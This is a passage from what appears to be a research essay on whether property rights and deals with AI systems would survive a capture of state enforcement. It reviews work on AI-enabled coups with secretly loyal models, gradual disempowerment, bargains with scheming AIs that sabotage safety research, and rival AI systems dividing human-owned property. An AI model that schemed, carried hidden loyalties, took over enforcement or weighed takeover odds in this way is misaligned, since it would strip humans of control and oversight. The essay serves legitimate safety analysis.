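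This calculation assumes that the guards stay as effective after the title fails as they were before. A rival that has beaten the police might well beat the guards too. If the guards' yearly risk of failure then rose to 30%, the guarded site would be worth 2, and keeping guards alongside the title would be worthwhile only if the title had more than a 15% chance of failing each year.

If advance warning gives a system that relies on the title alone an even chance of getting guards in place before a rival arrives, the threshold for preferring guards from the start doubles to 18.6%. The humans' offer would therefore stay attractive for longer during a slow, visible decline of the courts than under the threat of a sudden capture.

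### Enforcers that cannot refuse

Much of the risk in *h* is that somebody captures the enforcers. In their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could make this easier. People who seize a state have always needed help from soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse, but AI systems that can do the same work might comply.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could order AI systems that are loyal to the leader instead of the law. Somebody at an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into models that the army later buys. A small group could also have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion and hacking. The army would not have to be fully automated, since some coups have succeeded with a few battalions while the rest of the army stayed out.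 Their report is mainly about people who use AI to take power, but a misaligned AI system could presumably use the same methods.

Suppose an unlawful seizure of a data centre takes ten officers, each with a 30% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 97%. Ten copies of one AI model would probably all decide the same way, so the chance of a refusal would be about 30%.

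The same uniformity makes lawful orders more likely to be carried out. If ten officers are each 97% reliable and act independently, all ten do their duty 74% of the time. Ten identical machines would all do theirs 97% of the time, because they succeed or fail together. Stopped wages also would not lead machines to take bribes, as they might officers. An owner might therefore be safer with automated enforcers until somebody changed the model, which could turn all of them against the owner at once. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy from several suppliers, test for hidden loyalties and require AI systems to follow the law.

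*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how humans could lose control of the state without a coup. States look after their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments funded by oil depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI systems did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, other governments could end up in the same position. Automated police would also make it easier for governments to ignore protests, and AI systems might write laws too complicated for people to use without help.

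In that scenario, the registers could be accurate, evictions could be prompt and officials could be honest. AI systems would have secure titles, but the humans who had hoped to benefit from those titles would have little say over the courts. The comparison with oil states leaves it uncertain how far this would go. Norway became rich from oil and its government still answers to voters, perhaps because its democracy was already strong when the money arrived.

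In late 2026, armies and police use machines widely for transport and surveillance, but rarely for a bailiff's work. Ukraine's ground robots carried out more than 25,000 missions in August, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* (2026). Farr's *Ground Robots Are a Logistics Revolution First and a Combat One Second* (2026), drawing on defence ministry data and Bidochko's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (2026), reports that about 19 in 20 tasks are deliveries or evacuations in the units with the most robots.

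Ukraine has also tried attacking without soldiers, sending 28 armed robots at Russian lines, but Russian drones defeated them (Axe, 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*). Axe thinks the defeat matters little because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands.

Weapons that choose their own targets are less common. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that armed drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but not on a wide scale. The UN talks in Geneva in November ended without binding rules, but governments agreed to work on a possible accord until 2028.

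The change among American police is mostly in surveillance. By February 2026, more than 1,000 police, fire and other emergency agencies had permission to automate drone flights, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Automation lets one operator fly several drones at once, although not every agency with permission has started using it. *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (Guariglia, 2026) warns that no laws protect residents from police who want to use armed drones and robots.

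An owner who wants a building cleared still needs people to do it, but software already does much of the work of blocking a payment or closing a cloud computing account. If a rival AI system captured enforcement gradually, it could probably take over bank balances, share registers and rented computing well before it could evict anyone. An AI system that expected this would rather hold title to land with its own machines on it than money of equal value in a bank.

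### Deals that could survive a change of power

Some researchers have proposed deals that rely less on the legal system than owning a data centre does. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, is about AI systems that secretly work against their makers but are too weak to take over. Such a system can expect to be replaced soon by a more capable one, probably with different goals. Humans could offer to donate money to a foundation whose trustees would spend it on the system's goals, as long as this did no harm. In return, the system might prove that it is misaligned, report security flaws or stop sabotaging safety research.

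Most of the money would stay invested until society was stable and humans had better tools for checking whether the system had kept its word. If somebody else took over the state before then, the system would probably get nothing. The trustees can spend the fund only while banks and courts recognise them, and whoever took over could confiscate it, as the Bolsheviks confiscated the contents of safe-deposit boxes.

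This weakness is also part of the appeal for humans. Redwood Research points out that the deal gives the system a stake in a future where humans are in control, and so a reason to keep its side of the deal. A system with less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control by itself might accept a promise that humans have only a 50% chance of being able to keep.

Humans' offer to an early AI system would be weaker if the rival AI system already existed. Redwood Research argues that humans have a large advantage over a dangerous future system because they can negotiate openly with the early system today. A present-day rival could also negotiate and promise to match whatever humans had offered. The early system would then have to judge which side was more likely to win, as well as which was more likely to keep its promise.

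*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) suggests that an AI company sign ordinary contracts with named people, promising to pay each of them if its AI system is safe and useful for a fixed term. Each person separately promises the system to spend the money as it asks. The plan needs no new law, because courts already enforce contracts between companies and people. But no court will enforce a person's promise to the system, so the system has to trust each person to keep it. The system would probably want to choose people in several countries.

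Nardo concedes that the contracts might fail if someone consolidating power destroyed the legal system. Spreading the contracts over several countries helps if the trouble is local. Suppose there are four countries, each with a 20% chance of losing its courts. If these failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.16%. The expected payout is still only 80% of the money, but some payment is almost certain. If one AI system would take over either all four countries or none, the chance of collecting nothing is 20% again.

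In a comment on the proposal, Nardo wrote that most of its credibility would come from particular people's tendency to keep promises, and less from the legal mechanism. Such people could still keep their promises after the courts failed, but only if they had received the money and kept it out of reach of whoever had captured the state's enforcement.

Another commenter, Josh Snider, expected an AI takeover before any court had settled a dispute over such a contract. Snider suggested leaving disputes to a future, hopefully aligned, superintelligence. This plan could survive the loss of every human court, but whoever won the contest for control would decide how the superintelligence judged disputes. A third suggestion was to lock the money in a program on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, and have trusted people signal when it should pay out. A captured court could not easily stop the payment,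 but the AI system could use the money only if people would accept it for things the system needs, such as electricity.

An AI system also has to believe that an offer is real, which is hard when companies routinely test their systems in made-up situations. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* proposes an "honesty string", a fixed piece of text that a company would include in a message only when the rest of it was true. The company would filter the string out of messages from outsiders. It would also promise to compensate AI systems that had harmed their own interests by helping humans, and save copies of them so that far more capable AI could later work out what the company owed them.

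Both ideas depend on who controls the company. Whoever captured it would get the string and the saved copies. They could use the string to lie to a system that had learned to trust it, and could threaten to delete or alter the copies. Under the compensation plan, aligned superintelligences are expected to investigate the past eventually, if "nothing goes wrong first".

Deals that both sides can complete at once avoid most of these problems. A company could give an AI system a block of computing time as soon as the system revealed a security flaw that engineers could check. Nobody can take back computing time that the system has already used. Redwood Research favours immediate payment where a system can demonstrate better behaviour right away, partly because such payments build a record of kept promises.

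Humans cannot get ten years of restraint in a single exchange of this kind, but they could trade for it week by week, so that each side had to trust the other for only a week at a time. This arrangement could continue after long leases had become worthless, although either side could end it at a week's notice.

### Old registers as boundary lines

Titles might also outlast the courts because rival AI systems found them useful for dealing with each other. Suppose two systems are about equally strong, no one can enforce rules on either, and each would lose more by fighting over a site than it would gain by winning it. Each needs to predict where the other will resist, and many dividing lines would work. The economist Thomas Schelling used the term "focal point" for the solution that people in such a situation expect one another to choose. Existing property registers could serve as one, since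 both systems could hold copies.

A register has some advantages over possession as a basis for drawing the line. If the line depends on who holds what when the fighting stops, each system has a reason to grab as much as possible beforehand. If it follows the register from an earlier date, a last-minute grab gains nothing. Possession can also be unclear, which is enough to start fights in the hawk and dove game. For example, one system's robots might guard a data centre while the other system has the passwords.

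Former colonies have used old administrative lines as national borders. When Spain lost its American empire, the new republics generally took its internal boundaries as their borders. In 1964 most African governments pledged to respect the borders they had inherited at independence. Most of these lines lasted after the empires' officials had gone. But Spanish records were vague about the line between Ecuador and Peru, and the two countries were still fighting over it in 1995.

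A focal point can only help two sides settle on an outcome that both would accept. In Salib and Goldstein's example of a war between equals, both would accept any division that leaves each side with between 40% and 60% of all resources, and a register could settle which one they adopt. If the register gave one side only 20%, that side would do better to fight.

Human owners could lose everything even if property boundaries stayed in place. After independence, colonial borders similarly protected the new governments, but not the empires that had drawn them.

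The AI systems would then have to divide what the humans had owned without guidance from the register. Each might prefer to leave a site with humans rather than let its rival get it. Britain and France left Siam independent between their colonies partly for this reason, though both also took territory from it. But Russia, Prussia and Austria agreed on how to divide Poland, and by 1795 they had taken the whole country in three rounds without going to war with one another.
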